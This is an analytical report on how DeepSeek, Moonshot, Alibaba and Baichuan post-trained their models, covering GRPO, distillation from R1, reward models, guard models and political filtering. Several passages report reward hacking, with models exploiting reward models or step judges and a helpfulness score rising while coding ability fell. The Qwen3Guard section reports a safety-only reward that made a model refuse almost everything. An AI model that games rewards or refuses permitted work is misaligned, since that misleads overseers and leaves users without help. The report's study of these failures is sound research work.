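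DeepSeek's later tests of V2 and V3 give some indication of the alignment tax, the loss of existing abilities during post-training. On C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, V2 scored 81.4 percent as a base model and 78.6 as an assistant, and V3 fell from 90.1 to 86.5. On MMLU-Pro, a harder English exam, scores rose from 51.4 to 58.5 for V2 and from 64.4 to 75.9 for V3.

These differences come partly from how DeepSeek ran the tests. It gave the base models worked examples and measured which listed option they assigned the highest probability, while the assistants had to respond to an instruction. Writing out their reasoning may have helped the assistants on MMLU-Pro. The drop on C-Eval is therefore weak evidence of lost knowledge, though Baidu measured a similar drop on short factual questions in Chinese after post-training ERNIE 5.0.

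### An unreleased reasoning model trains V3

For V3, DeepSeek again assembled about 1.5 million SFT examples. DeepSeek-V2.5, an update of V2, generated the answers for creative writing, role-play and simple questions, and human annotators checked them. The data for mathematics, programming contests and logic puzzles came from an internal DeepSeek-R1 model, which was still unreleased when V3 came out in December 2024.

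Its answers were accurate but too long and badly formatted, and the model tended to overthink. Training V3 directly on them would have passed on these habits. DeepSeek instead put an intermediate model between the two, in a procedure with four steps:

1. The team chose a field, such as programming, and collected two answers to each problem. One was an ordinary, concise answer. The other came from R1 and was paired with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the problem, that asked the model to reflect on its work and verify it.
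2. It trained an expert model for that field on both kinds of answer, using SFT.
3. It continued with reinforcement learning, sampling the expert's answers with more randomness than usual so that they mixed the two styles. After hundreds of steps, the expert had picked up R1's habits of checking its work and used them even without the system prompt.
4. The expert then wrote many solutions, and rejection sampling selected those that were both correct and concise. These became V3's training examples.

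The team tested the value of such data on V2.5:

| DeepSeek-V2.5 trained on | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Average length (tokens) | Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chains of thought | 31.1 | 718 | 74.6 | 769 |
| Data from the experts | 37.4 | 783 | 83.2 | 1,510 |

The model's score rose by 8.6 points in mathematics, with answers almost twice as long, and by 6.3 points in programming, with answers only 9 percent longer. The finished V3 scored 39.2 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 16.7 percent for V2.5 and 23.3 percent for Qwen2.5-72B. DeepSeek credits distillation from R1 for V3's lead in mathematics, although V3 also had a stronger base model than V2.5.

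V3 and R1 each drew on the other. DeepSeek built the R1 it released in January 2025 from V3's base model and reused V3's non-reasoning SFT data, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

### Rules, reward models and the model as judge

V3's reinforcement learning used GRPO on prompts ranging from mathematics and programming to writing and role-play. Where possible, a program set the reward. For mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a marked box so that the program could find it. For programming problems, the program ran the model's code against test cases. DeepSeek preferred such checks because they make it hard for a model to earn a reward for a bad answer.

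A reward model scored the rest. If a question had a reference answer that could be worded in many ways, the reward model judged whether the response matched it. For a poem or a story, it scored the response using only the request. DeepSeek trained this reward model from V3's SFT checkpoints, on examples that included both the score and the reasoning behind it, to reduce reward hacking, in which a model learns to get higher scores without doing the task better. A reward model trained to give reasons may be less likely to reward length or a confident tone.

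V3 itself also judged answers to open-ended questions. DeepSeek had the model judge an answer several times and used the result of a vote among those verdicts as feedback. On RewardBench, which tests how well a judge picks the better of two answers, V3 scored 87.0 percent with a single verdict and 89.6 with a vote among six. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the other models tested, scored 88.7. Voting removes some random errors, but it can't correct a preference that affects all six verdicts.

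DeepSeek credits this approach to constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model judges answers by written principles. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that the approach greatly improved V3 in subjective evaluations, but it gives no comparison with a version trained without it. The report also does not list the principles, and its description would fit rules about clarity and politeness as well as rules about how to answer political questions.

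### Borrowed parts and new ones

One common account of DeepSeek is that it followed Western recipes until R1. Its papers are careful about credit, which makes the claim fairly easy to check:

| Part of the training | First of these models to use it | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, then DPO | DeepSeek LLM | OpenAI's recipe and Stanford's algorithm |
| Clipped updates and a drift penalty | DeepSeekMath | OpenAI's PPO and RLHF |
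| Formula for estimating drift | DeepSeekMath | John Schulman, the lead author of PPO |
| Training data for the reward model | DeepSeekMath | Math-Shepherd, an earlier paper that Wang and Shao co-wrote |
| Group mean and standard deviation in place of a value network | DeepSeekMath | DeepSeek |
| Experts that blend long reasoning with concise answers | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek's combination of known methods |
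| The model's own verdicts as feedback | DeepSeek-V3 | Anthropic's constitutional AI |

The account is right about DeepSeek LLM and right that SFT generally comes before learning from rewards or preferences, but it is wrong about the algorithm. GRPO keeps most of PPO but replaces one of its most computationally demanding parts, and DeepSeek had made that change almost a year before R1.

DeepSeek moved from DPO to reinforcement learning at about the time that Meta did the reverse. According to RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Meta's Llama 2 used rejection sampling and PPO, while Llama 3, released in July 2024, used several rounds of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO.

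*Reasoning Curriculum* attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and the success of R1. But Alibaba had adopted GRPO for Qwen2.5 before R1 appeared, so the algorithm was influential in China before it became famous abroad.

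## DeepSeek-R1, Kimi and the open reasoning models

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released two reasoning models with open weights, R1-Zero and R1. In the same week Moonshot described a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5. OpenAI had shown with o1 four months earlier that long chains of thought help a model solve much harder problems, but it did not publish its training method. DeepSeek and Moonshot both published theirs, and the two methods had a lot in common.

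### R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from V3's base model without SFT because it suspected that imitating human solutions would limit what the model tried. It used a short template to tell the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. GRPO then compared 16 answers to each question. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the tags properly. DeepSeek avoided reward models here because it had seen models learn to exploit them in long training runs.

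Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7 percent. Its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. On hard problems, attempts in which the model checks its work and tries again are more likely to reach the right answer, so GRPO reinforces these habits. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent.

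DeepSeek describes the longer thinking as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation", which is too strong. At step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both the scores and the answer length jumped at that point. The word "wait" was rare until step 4,000 and became common only after step 8,000.

The base model's pretraining data also contained plenty of reasoning, including much mathematics and code, and web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. To test whether those answers were necessary, DeepSeek applied similar training to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own post-trained version. So the method can work without text from earlier reasoning models, though this small model still scored far below R1-Zero.

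R1-Zero was a poor assistant. It mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought, its reasoning was hard to read, and its final summary often gave only the bare answer. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions, it scored 46.6 percent, while the ordinary V3 chatbot scored 86.1.

### The four stages of R1

With R1, DeepSeek tried to keep R1-Zero's reasoning and fix its other problems. The team began with a cold start, like the one Alibaba later used for Qwen3. They had R1-Zero write several solutions to each of thousands of questions and kept those that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, V3 rewrote more to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then trained V3's base model on these examples.

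The next stage was reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with an added reward for consistent language. This reward is the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language, so for a Chinese question, a chain with 900 Chinese words out of 1,000 gets a reward of 0.9. In an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward stopped the model from mixing languages but slightly lowered its coding scores.

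In the third stage, DeepSeek used the improved model to generate new SFT data. It collected about 600,000 correct reasoning examples through rejection sampling and added 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks. It then went back to V3's base model and trained it on all 800,000 examples, so the second-stage model contributed to R1 only through the answers it had generated.

The last stage was reinforcement learning on both reasoning and general requests. Programs checked the answers to reasoning tasks, and two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, scored the responses to general requests. These preference rewards were used only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model learned to exploit them when it trained on them for longer. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's results in programming contests got worse.

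| Model | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Instructions (IFEval) | Open requests (ArenaHard, judged by GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 50.0 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| After the cold start | 59.0 | 57.5 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| After reasoning RL | 74.0 | 63.5 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| After SFT on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 64.6 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 65.9 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

The cold start made the model far better at following instructions but lowered its mathematics score by 19 points, which later stages recovered. R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on the science test GPQA Diamond (71.5 to 75.8) and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8 to 88.1).

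DeepSeek also reported two methods that failed for R1. Scoring each step of a solution had helped DeepSeekMath, but for R1 the team found that steps were hard to define and judge, and that the model could easily exploit the judge. The team also tried the kind of tree search that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used to play Go, but the search got stuck because text can continue in far more ways than a Go position allows.

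### Distilling R1 or training small models directly

DeepSeek trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 examples, using SFT alone. It then asked whether a small model could do as well by practising for itself. The team gave Qwen2.5-32B more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science questions, and compared the result with the distilled model of the same size:

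| 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained directly with reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Distillation did clearly better than direct training and needed much less computation, not counting what was used to make R1. ByteDance later reached 50 percent on the same AIME by directly training the same base model in half as many steps, so the direct-training result could be roughly reproduced and improved.

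The experiment doesn't establish the limit of what reinforcement learning can do at this size. In March, Alibaba's QwQ-32B beat the distilled model on the AIME, though its undisclosed training data may include examples from a stronger model. DeepSeek suggested that adding reinforcement learning after distillation would help, but left testing this to others.

### What the *Nature* version added

On 17 September 2025, *Nature* published a revised paper on R1, along with the reports of its eight reviewers. Few developers had submitted a large language model to peer review. The revised text is much longer than the January report and gives R1-Zero's AIME score as 77.9 percent instead of 71.0.

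The most widely quoted addition was the cost, which DeepSeek put at $294,000, based on 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 processors at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. R1-Zero accounted for $202,000, R1 for $82,000 and the SFT data for $10,000. The total excludes salaries, earlier experiments on smaller models and the training of the base model, V3, which DeepSeek estimated at about $5.6 million on the same assumption. R1's post-training used about 5 percent as many processor hours as V3's training, while InstructGPT's used less than 2 percent as much computation as its pretraining.

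The revision also reports 26,000 reinforcement learning questions in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, plus 8,000 bugs to fix. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the training schedule. At 32 questions a step, 10,400 steps use about 333,000 questions, which DeepSeek equates with 1.6 passes through the data. That would require about 208,000 different questions, more than twice the number reported. The reported numbers may cover only R1's data, not R1-Zero's.

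DeepSeek states that V3's pretraining text came from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that it did not deliberately add synthetic data. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI models. Reviewers could ask for such statements but couldn't inspect the data, and the statements do not settle the wider dispute over distillation from American models.

The revised paper is also more careful about R1's human tone. The first-person style of R1's reasoning comes largely from the cold-start examples, where DeepSeek preferred it because users liked it. The revision warns that this style can lead users to trust the model more than they should, and attributes it to choices by DeepSeek's engineers, not to human-like intelligence.

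Other additions include a safety evaluation and a direct comparison of GRPO with PPO, which the original GRPO paper lacked. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting, but nearly matched it after tuning.

To keep R1 from memorizing test questions, DeepSeek removed training texts that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with a test. This filter, like Alibaba's, misses paraphrases. The 2025 AIME gives better evidence of whether R1 can solve problems it hasn't seen, because the competition took place after R1's release. R1 solved 75 percent of the 15 problems DeepSeek used, and Alibaba later reported 70 percent for R1 on that year's competition.

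### Kimi k1.5

In training k1.5, Moonshot treated the length of the chain of thought as something to scale up, like model size. The company let answers run to 128,000 tokens during reinforcement learning. In a long answer, the model can explore an approach, abandon it and try another, which gives it some of the benefits of tree search without a separate search program.

Moonshot used partial rollouts to keep long answers from delaying a whole batch. Each round of training has a limit on new tokens per answer. If an answer hits the limit before it is finished, the system saves it and resumes in the next round. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, a 40,000-token solution takes three rounds, and shorter answers can go into training in the meantime.

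Like DeepSeek, Moonshot did not use a value network. Moonshot argued that a value network would penalize a wrong step in the model's reasoning as soon as it appeared, even if the model went on to notice the mistake and recover. It wanted the model to learn to recover in this way, so it judged only the outcome.

Its update starts from the RLHF objective, with the current model $\pi_i$ as the reference for each round. The best possible model then has the same form as in DPO, and rearranging that formula gives an equation that the best model must satisfy. Moonshot trained the model to reduce the squared error in this equation:

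$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r-\tau\log Z-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_i(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\tau$ sets how strongly the update resists change. DPO eliminated $Z$ by subtracting the expression for one answer from that for another. Moonshot approximated $\tau\log Z$ by the average reward of several answers to the same question. The update raises the probability of answers with above-average rewards and lowers that of the rest, much as GRPO does, but without dividing by the standard deviation. If two answers in eight are correct, the correct ones get a weight of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 under GRPO.

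Moonshot also had the model guess the answer to each question without reasoning, and dropped the question if any of eight guesses was right. It excluded multiple-choice questions. DeepSeek's science questions were all multiple choice, with four to eight options, so a blind guess would earn the reward between 12 and 25 percent of the time.

Long reasoning is expensive to run, so Moonshot added a reward for brevity. Among the answers to one question, it gives each the value

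$$\lambda=0.5-\frac{\text{length}-\text{shortest}}{\text{longest}-\text{shortest}}.$$

If the answers range from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens gains 0.5 and a correct one of 6,000 loses 0.5. Wrong answers can lose points for being long but can't gain any for being short, because otherwise training could reward the model for stopping before it solved the problem. Moonshot phased in the penalty because it slowed learning at the start.

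It also trained a version for short answers from the long-reasoning model, and compared four ways to do so:

- Averaging the weights of the long-reasoning model and a model that gives short answers.
- Sampling eight answers and using the shortest correct one for SFT.
- Running DPO with the shortest correct answer as the preferred one and longer answers as the rejected ones.
- Running further reinforcement learning with the length penalty and a lower limit on length.

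The last method gave the best balance of score and length. By Moonshot's measurements, the long version scored 77.5 percent on the 2024 AIME, close to R1, and the short version scored 60.8 percent. Outsiders could download and test R1, but they had to rely on Moonshot's account of k1.5's training because Moonshot did not publish the model's weights.

### Kimi K2 and tasks without a right answer

R1 and k1.5 improved most on tasks where a program could check the answer. Moonshot tried to extend the approach to other tasks with K2, which it released with open weights in July 2025. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active per token, and emphasizes training the model to act as an agent.

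Moonshot built practice environments on a large scale. It collected thousands of real software tools, generated many more artificial ones, and had models invent tasks that used them. A simulated user made requests, a simulator returned the tools' results, and a judge kept only the attempts that met the task's criteria. For programming tasks, Moonshot ran the code on real computers, because a simulator can be wrong about what code does.

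The reinforcement learning that followed combined two kinds of reward. Programs checked K2's answers on tasks involving mathematics, code and precise instructions. For open-ended requests, K2 compared its own answers in pairs against written rubrics. Some rubrics described general qualities of a good answer, such as clarity and relevance. Others prohibited known tricks, such as opening with praise for the user's question.

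A model that grades its own answers can drift towards reinforcing its existing biases. Moonshot therefore kept training the judge on tasks with checked answers, hoping that better judgement there would carry over to essays and advice. The link is plausible but indirect, because mathematics problems don't test whether the judge can recognize tact in a condolence letter. Moonshot warned that the rubrics might favor confident answers even when a question is ambiguous.

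### Specialists and their students

DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, combined reasoning with agent training. DeepSeek first trained specialist models for mathematics, programming, logic and several kinds of agent task. It used their answers as SFT data for a single model, which it then trained with one mixed round of GRPO. For the agent tasks, the company built more than 1,800 artificial environments with problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as planning a trip that meets a budget and other conditions. DeepSeek said post-training cost more than 10 percent as much as pretraining, about twice R1's share.

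DeepSeek-V4, like V3.2, learns from specialist models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each specialist goes through SFT and then GRPO in its own field, and a single student model then learns from all of them by on-policy distillation, as in Baidu's ERNIE 5.1. V3.2 had instead learned from texts its specialists wrote.

With several teachers, the training system sends each task to the teacher for its field. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on another developer's coding model, gives a simple version of the signal:

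$$a_t=\mathrm{clip}\left(\log\frac{q_d(y_t)}{p(y_t)},\,-c,\,c\right).$$

$p$ is the probability the student gave the token it wrote, and $q_d$ is the probability the field's teacher gives that token. If the student wrote a wrong digit that it had given 80 percent and the teacher gives 5 percent, the signal is about −2.8, which makes the student less likely to write that digit. The limit $c$ keeps one token with an extreme signal from dominating the update. The teacher's probabilities take tool results into account, but those results don't count as text the student wrote.

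Moonshot's January 2026 model, K2.5, works with both text and images. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a supervised fine-tuning step called "zero-vision SFT", which uses only text examples. Training on images comes later, in reinforcement learning. The same report introduces Agent Swarm, in which a coordinating model divides a task among several copies that work in parallel. Moonshot trains the coordinator and keeps the copies' weights fixed, which makes it easier to tell whether the coordinator's decisions or the copies' earned the reward. The company claims that Agent Swarm cuts waiting time by a factor of up to 4.5 compared with a single agent.

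K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active per token, according to *Kimi K3* (2026). Third-party notes on *Kimi K3* say that post-training starts with SFT, then uses reinforcement learning to train nine experts, and then combines them all through on-policy distillation. Each expert covers one field at one level of thinking effort. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), lists low, high and maximum effort, so the nine experts probably cover three fields at three levels each. If so, the low-effort experts serve the same purpose as k1.5's separate short version, and one model learns to reason briefly or at length.

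### Results that outsiders have checked

Open weights let others measure what the finished models can do. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) tested many of them on the same 30 AIME problems and lists each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. The Kimi release dates below, except K2 Thinking's, come from *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026).

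| Model | Release | ECI | AIME problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.0 | 26 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.0 | 27 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.1 | 28 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.4 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 149.1 | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | August 2026 | 155.3 | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | 154.9 | 29 |

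R1-Zero became known for its AIME results, but the exam hardly separates these models any more. V4 Pro's August update gained six points on the index without solving any more AIME problems. Scores also depend on test conditions. TestingCatalog repeats Moonshot's figure of 99.1 percent for K2 Thinking on the 2025 AIME, but the model could run Python code in that test.

K3's standing depends on the test. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) found K3 close to the best models on popular benchmarks and second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one test of office work. The Decoder reports that K3's cyber skills were far behind those of frontier models in an independent British test, and that its mathematics also lags.

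Outside researchers have checked the training methods less than the scores. They have repeated R1-Zero's basic result on smaller models, and anyone can test the value of R1's reasoning examples by training on its outputs. *Open-MOPD* (2026) provides an open recipe for distillation from several teachers, covering mathematics, code and following instructions. It addresses the student's tendency to learn some teachers' skills better than others, a problem V4 and K3 may share. Such work can show that a method is sound at a small scale, but nobody outside the companies has repeated the full training of R1, V4 or K3. The evidence for K2's self-judging and K2.5's gains from Agent Swarm comes mainly from Moonshot's own experiments.

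## How developers say they trained for safety and content rules

R1's last round of training included a safety reward, and most Chinese developers describe something similar. In their reports, they explain how they collected harmful prompts, scored answers and filtered what users see. They say much less about political content, although a chatbot must handle it correctly before it can be released to the public in China. Some developers mention it briefly or include it under a broader heading, such as legal compliance, and others leave it out.

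### Baichuan 2 and its "sensitive topics"

*Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) gives one of the fullest early accounts. It describes safety work at every stage, starting with the pretraining text. Baichuan used rules and classifiers to remove violence, pornography, racial discrimination and hate speech. It also selected several million Chinese and English web pages from hundreds of reputable sites, on subjects such as policy, law and traditional virtues, and gave them extra weight in training. The description of the filter doesn't mention politics, but the favored pages on policy and law probably include official texts.

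For post-training, ten internet security specialists wrote the first safety prompts, and the team built answers to them from relevant passages in the pretraining data. This produced about 1,000 examples, enough to train a first version of the model. The specialists then directed 50 outsourced annotators in attacking that version, which produced 200,000 attack prompts. The team used DPO to fix particular weaknesses with little labelled data, then PPO with a reward model that combined helpfulness and harmlessness.

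Building answers from retrieved passages could steer how the model replies. If the passage for a political question came from a government website, the model would learn to reply in official language. The paper includes none of these answers, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

Only Baichuan's safety test mentions politics by name. The test has 70,000 prompts in seven equal categories. One category, "sensitive topics", covers racial hatred, international political issues, legal loopholes and relations between humans and AI. Its sample questions include "Do you support hegemonism?" "Hegemonism" is a standard term in Chinese diplomacy, usually aimed at the United States.

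Baichuan 2's advantage comes almost entirely from the sensitive-topics category. Its 13-billion-parameter version scored 87.1 percent there, compared with 53.4 for Meta's Llama 2 of the same size. Across the other six categories, Baichuan 2 averaged 99.1 and Llama 2 averaged 98.7. Llama 2 may have scored poorly on sensitive topics because it was not trained to Baichuan's standard for a proper answer. But Zhipu's ChatGLM2, also a Chinese model, scored only 61.8, about the same as Vicuna, an American model, at 61.0. The test may therefore measure how well a model matches Baichuan's own training more than how well it complies with Chinese rules in general.

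### Safety categories and reward models

The start-up 01.AI calls its safety program the Responsible AI Safety Engine, or RAISE. *Yi* (2024) lists 14 concerns that the company covered in its SFT data. The list includes self-harm, hate speech, superstition and "religious sensitivities", but not politics. The company mixed examples of each into its ordinary conversation data and added prompts that imitate attacks.

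Later that year, *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) described extending RAISE to the running service, with one filter for user inputs and another for the model's outputs. The output filter's checks include "legal compliance". In China that would have to cover the political prohibitions in the Interim Measures, but the report does not list them.

Developers also had to decide how to weigh safety against other qualities. Zhipu had combined helpfulness and safety in one score. In Baichuan's later method, annotators ranked a group of answers and also gave each answer separate scores for helpfulness, fluency and safety, according to *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (2024). This fits TC260-003, which Baichuan had helped to draft and which requires separate annotation rules for usefulness and safety.

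The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a conditional reward model, which applies different preferences depending on its system prompt. One model can therefore replace several, scoring the same answer differently under different prompts. For example, a frank account of a protest might score well under a prompt to reward informative answers and badly under one to avoid political risk. The laboratory presents the method as a way to reconcile conflicting preferences, not as a political control. But a developer using it could publish its whole training method and keep its content policy private, since the policy could be written in a few lines of the system prompt.

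DeepSeek trained a separate safety reward model for R1, using 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. The labels followed "predefined safety guidelines", which *DeepSeek-R1* does not set out in its account of the training. The helpfulness reward model scored only R1's final answer, while the safety reward model also scored the chain of thought. Each general prompt belonged to either the safety set or the helpfulness set, and R1's response received only that set's reward. A refusal on a safety prompt could therefore earn as much as a careful answer, and only the helpfulness prompts would discourage R1 from refusing too often.

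### Qwen3Guard and the cost of refusing

Alibaba tested using safety as the only reward, with Qwen3Guard, a guard model that classifies prompts and answers instead of writing replies. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes three labels: safe, unsafe and controversial. To find controversial cases, the team trained classifiers on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples and looked for items the classifiers disagreed on. An operator can run Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which treats controversial material as unsafe, or in loose mode, which allows it.

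In the first experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model earned 1 if Qwen3Guard judged both its reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The second experiment used a separate model's helpfulness score, $h$, and added penalties:

$$r=\begin{cases}\min(-10,\,h) & \text{if the reasoning or answer is unsafe,}\\ \min(-5,\,h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal,}\\ h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

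If $h$ is 3, a safe answer earns 3, a refusal −5 and an unsafe answer −10. Alibaba tested the results on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, and used two other models as judges so that Qwen3Guard would not grade its own work:

| Qwen3-4B with thinking off | Safe, judged by WildGuard (%) | Safe, judged by a larger Qwen3 (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 64.7 | 47.5 | 12.9 |
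| Rewarded for safety only | 100.0 | 99.7 | 96.6 |
| Rewarded for safety and helpfulness | 98.1 | 86.5 | 5.3 |

The first model learned to refuse almost everything. The second refused less often than the original, so it must have learned to respond to harmful requests with safe material. How well it did this depends on the judge used. The training also lowered its score on a graduate-level science test from 55.9 to 51.2 percent with thinking on.

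The second reward is two-sided, like the filing tests. If the guard classifies an accurate answer to a political question as unsafe, the highest reward goes to a response that sounds helpful but leaves out the forbidden part. Alibaba's experiment used general harmful prompts, so it doesn't show that anyone trained a model this way on politics.

Qwen3Guard's policy lists "Politically Sensitive Topics" as a category but defines them as deliberately creating or spreading false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. Read literally, this definition does not cover accurate criticism.

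The team's own test results leave more room for doubt. Alibaba built PolST, a Chinese test set on political topics, and compared its guard model with others on it. The scores below are F1 scores, which are high only when a model catches most harmful items and raises few false alarms.

| Guard model | General prompts in Chinese | Political prompts | Political answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 70.3 | 19.8 | 28.0 |
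| WildGuard-7B | 82.0 | 17.8 | 17.7 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 87.2 | 48.3 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 88.0 | 88.6 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 84.8 | 72.3 | 85.3 |

As in Baichuan's test, the models' scores are much closer on general safety than on politics. The other guards may lack a category for political disinformation, or Alibaba may label content harmful that other developers consider ordinary discussion. Qwen3Guard's score on political prompts drops 16 points in loose mode, which suggests that it labels many of them controversial. An operator could therefore use strict mode for a service in China and loose mode elsewhere.

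Evidence from Taiwan supports the second explanation. *TWGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model for Taiwanese users, examined 21 harmless prompts that Qwen3Guard had flagged in strict mode. Eighteen concerned politics, and many were general discussions of public figures with no harmful intent. The sample is small, and Taiwanese annotators decided what counted as harmless. Still, a guard model that checked only for deliberate falsehoods should not have flagged these discussions.

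Some guard models have a broader written policy. *SingGuard* (2026) lists five kinds of politically sensitive content, including "subversive political advocacy", "nihilistic" accounts of sensitive historical events, and malicious caricatures of political leaders. This list is much closer to the prohibitions in the Interim Measures than Alibaba's definition is.

### The filter around R1

The supplement to R1's *Nature* paper describes a two-step filter on DeepSeek's official service. The system first compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the whole exchange to another model, DeepSeek-V3, with a prompt that sets out 11 safety standards. V3 explains its judgement and lists the numbers of any standards the answer breaks, and the service then decides whether to retract the answer. This would explain some of the nearly complete answers that Ablove and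 colleagues saw disappear from Chinese services.

DeepSeek published the review prompt in full. Most of its standards would be familiar in any country, such as those against hate speech, weapons advice and invented medical claims. One forbids teaching users to "bypass network restrictions", which in China would cover advice on reaching blocked foreign websites. Another requires responses to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations".

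That last standard is broad enough to cover all political censorship, but it names no topics. If a user asks about a banned protest, for example, V3 must rely on what it learned about local policy in training, because no standard mentions protests. The keyword list would show which political subjects trigger a review, but DeepSeek describes it only as common terms from "ethical and safety scenarios".

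DeepSeek also reports R1's average safety score on six public benchmarks, which was 95.0 percent with the filter and 85.9 percent without it, compared with 94.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The whole difference between R1's two averages comes from HarmBench, where it scored 89.3 percent with the filter and 35.0 percent without. The other five benchmarks have only one score each, which DeepSeek counted in both averages, so the figures don't show how the filter affects most kinds of harmful request. DeepSeek attributes much of the low HarmBench score to R1 writing out copyrighted song lyrics on request.

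On HarmBench, R1's safety score without the filter rose from 35 to 58 percent when the reasoning was hidden. About a third of the unsafe responses therefore seem to have been unsafe only because of their reasoning, even though the safety reward had covered it.

### What filing requires and the reports leave out

The safety sections of *Baichuan 2* and *Yi* and DeepSeek's account of R1's safety reward do not describe the banks of political questions that the filing tests require. Baichuan 2 came out before TC260 published the pass marks for those tests, but the political prohibitions already applied.

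Companies have reasons not to publish a list of forbidden subjects. Most of these reports are written in English for researchers and customers abroad, on whom such a list would make a poor impression. It would also help users get around the controls. The omission could also mean that a company does its political training separately, for the Chinese service, or relies on filters, though filters alone may not satisfy TC260-003. The reports alone don't show which explanation is right, and the omission is not evidence that the released weights are free of political training.

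### Outside tests of harmful requests

Developers' claims about ordinary safety are easier to check. The most prominent checks come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Department of Commerce. In 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, with four American models on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. It found that the DeepSeek models lagged behind the American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also warns that security flaws and censorship may endanger developers, consumers and national security.

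CAISI has a stake in the outcome of its evaluation. According to MeriTalk, the evaluation followed from President Trump's AI Action Plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". This is a reason to look at each test separately instead of relying on the overall verdict, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

CAISI's later evaluations have mostly measured Chinese models' capabilities, so they provide little evidence about what the models refuse. Its tests of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking covered cyber skills, software engineering, science and mathematics. NIST called the model the most capable from China at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier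 by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

The assessment of Kimi K3 looked at both ability and safeguards. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model's cyber skills and published the results on 23 July 2026, days before Moonshot was due to release the weights, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test used 41 real flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Another simulated an attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results:

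| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on browser flaws | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws that gave full control | 20 of 41 | 0 | 0 |
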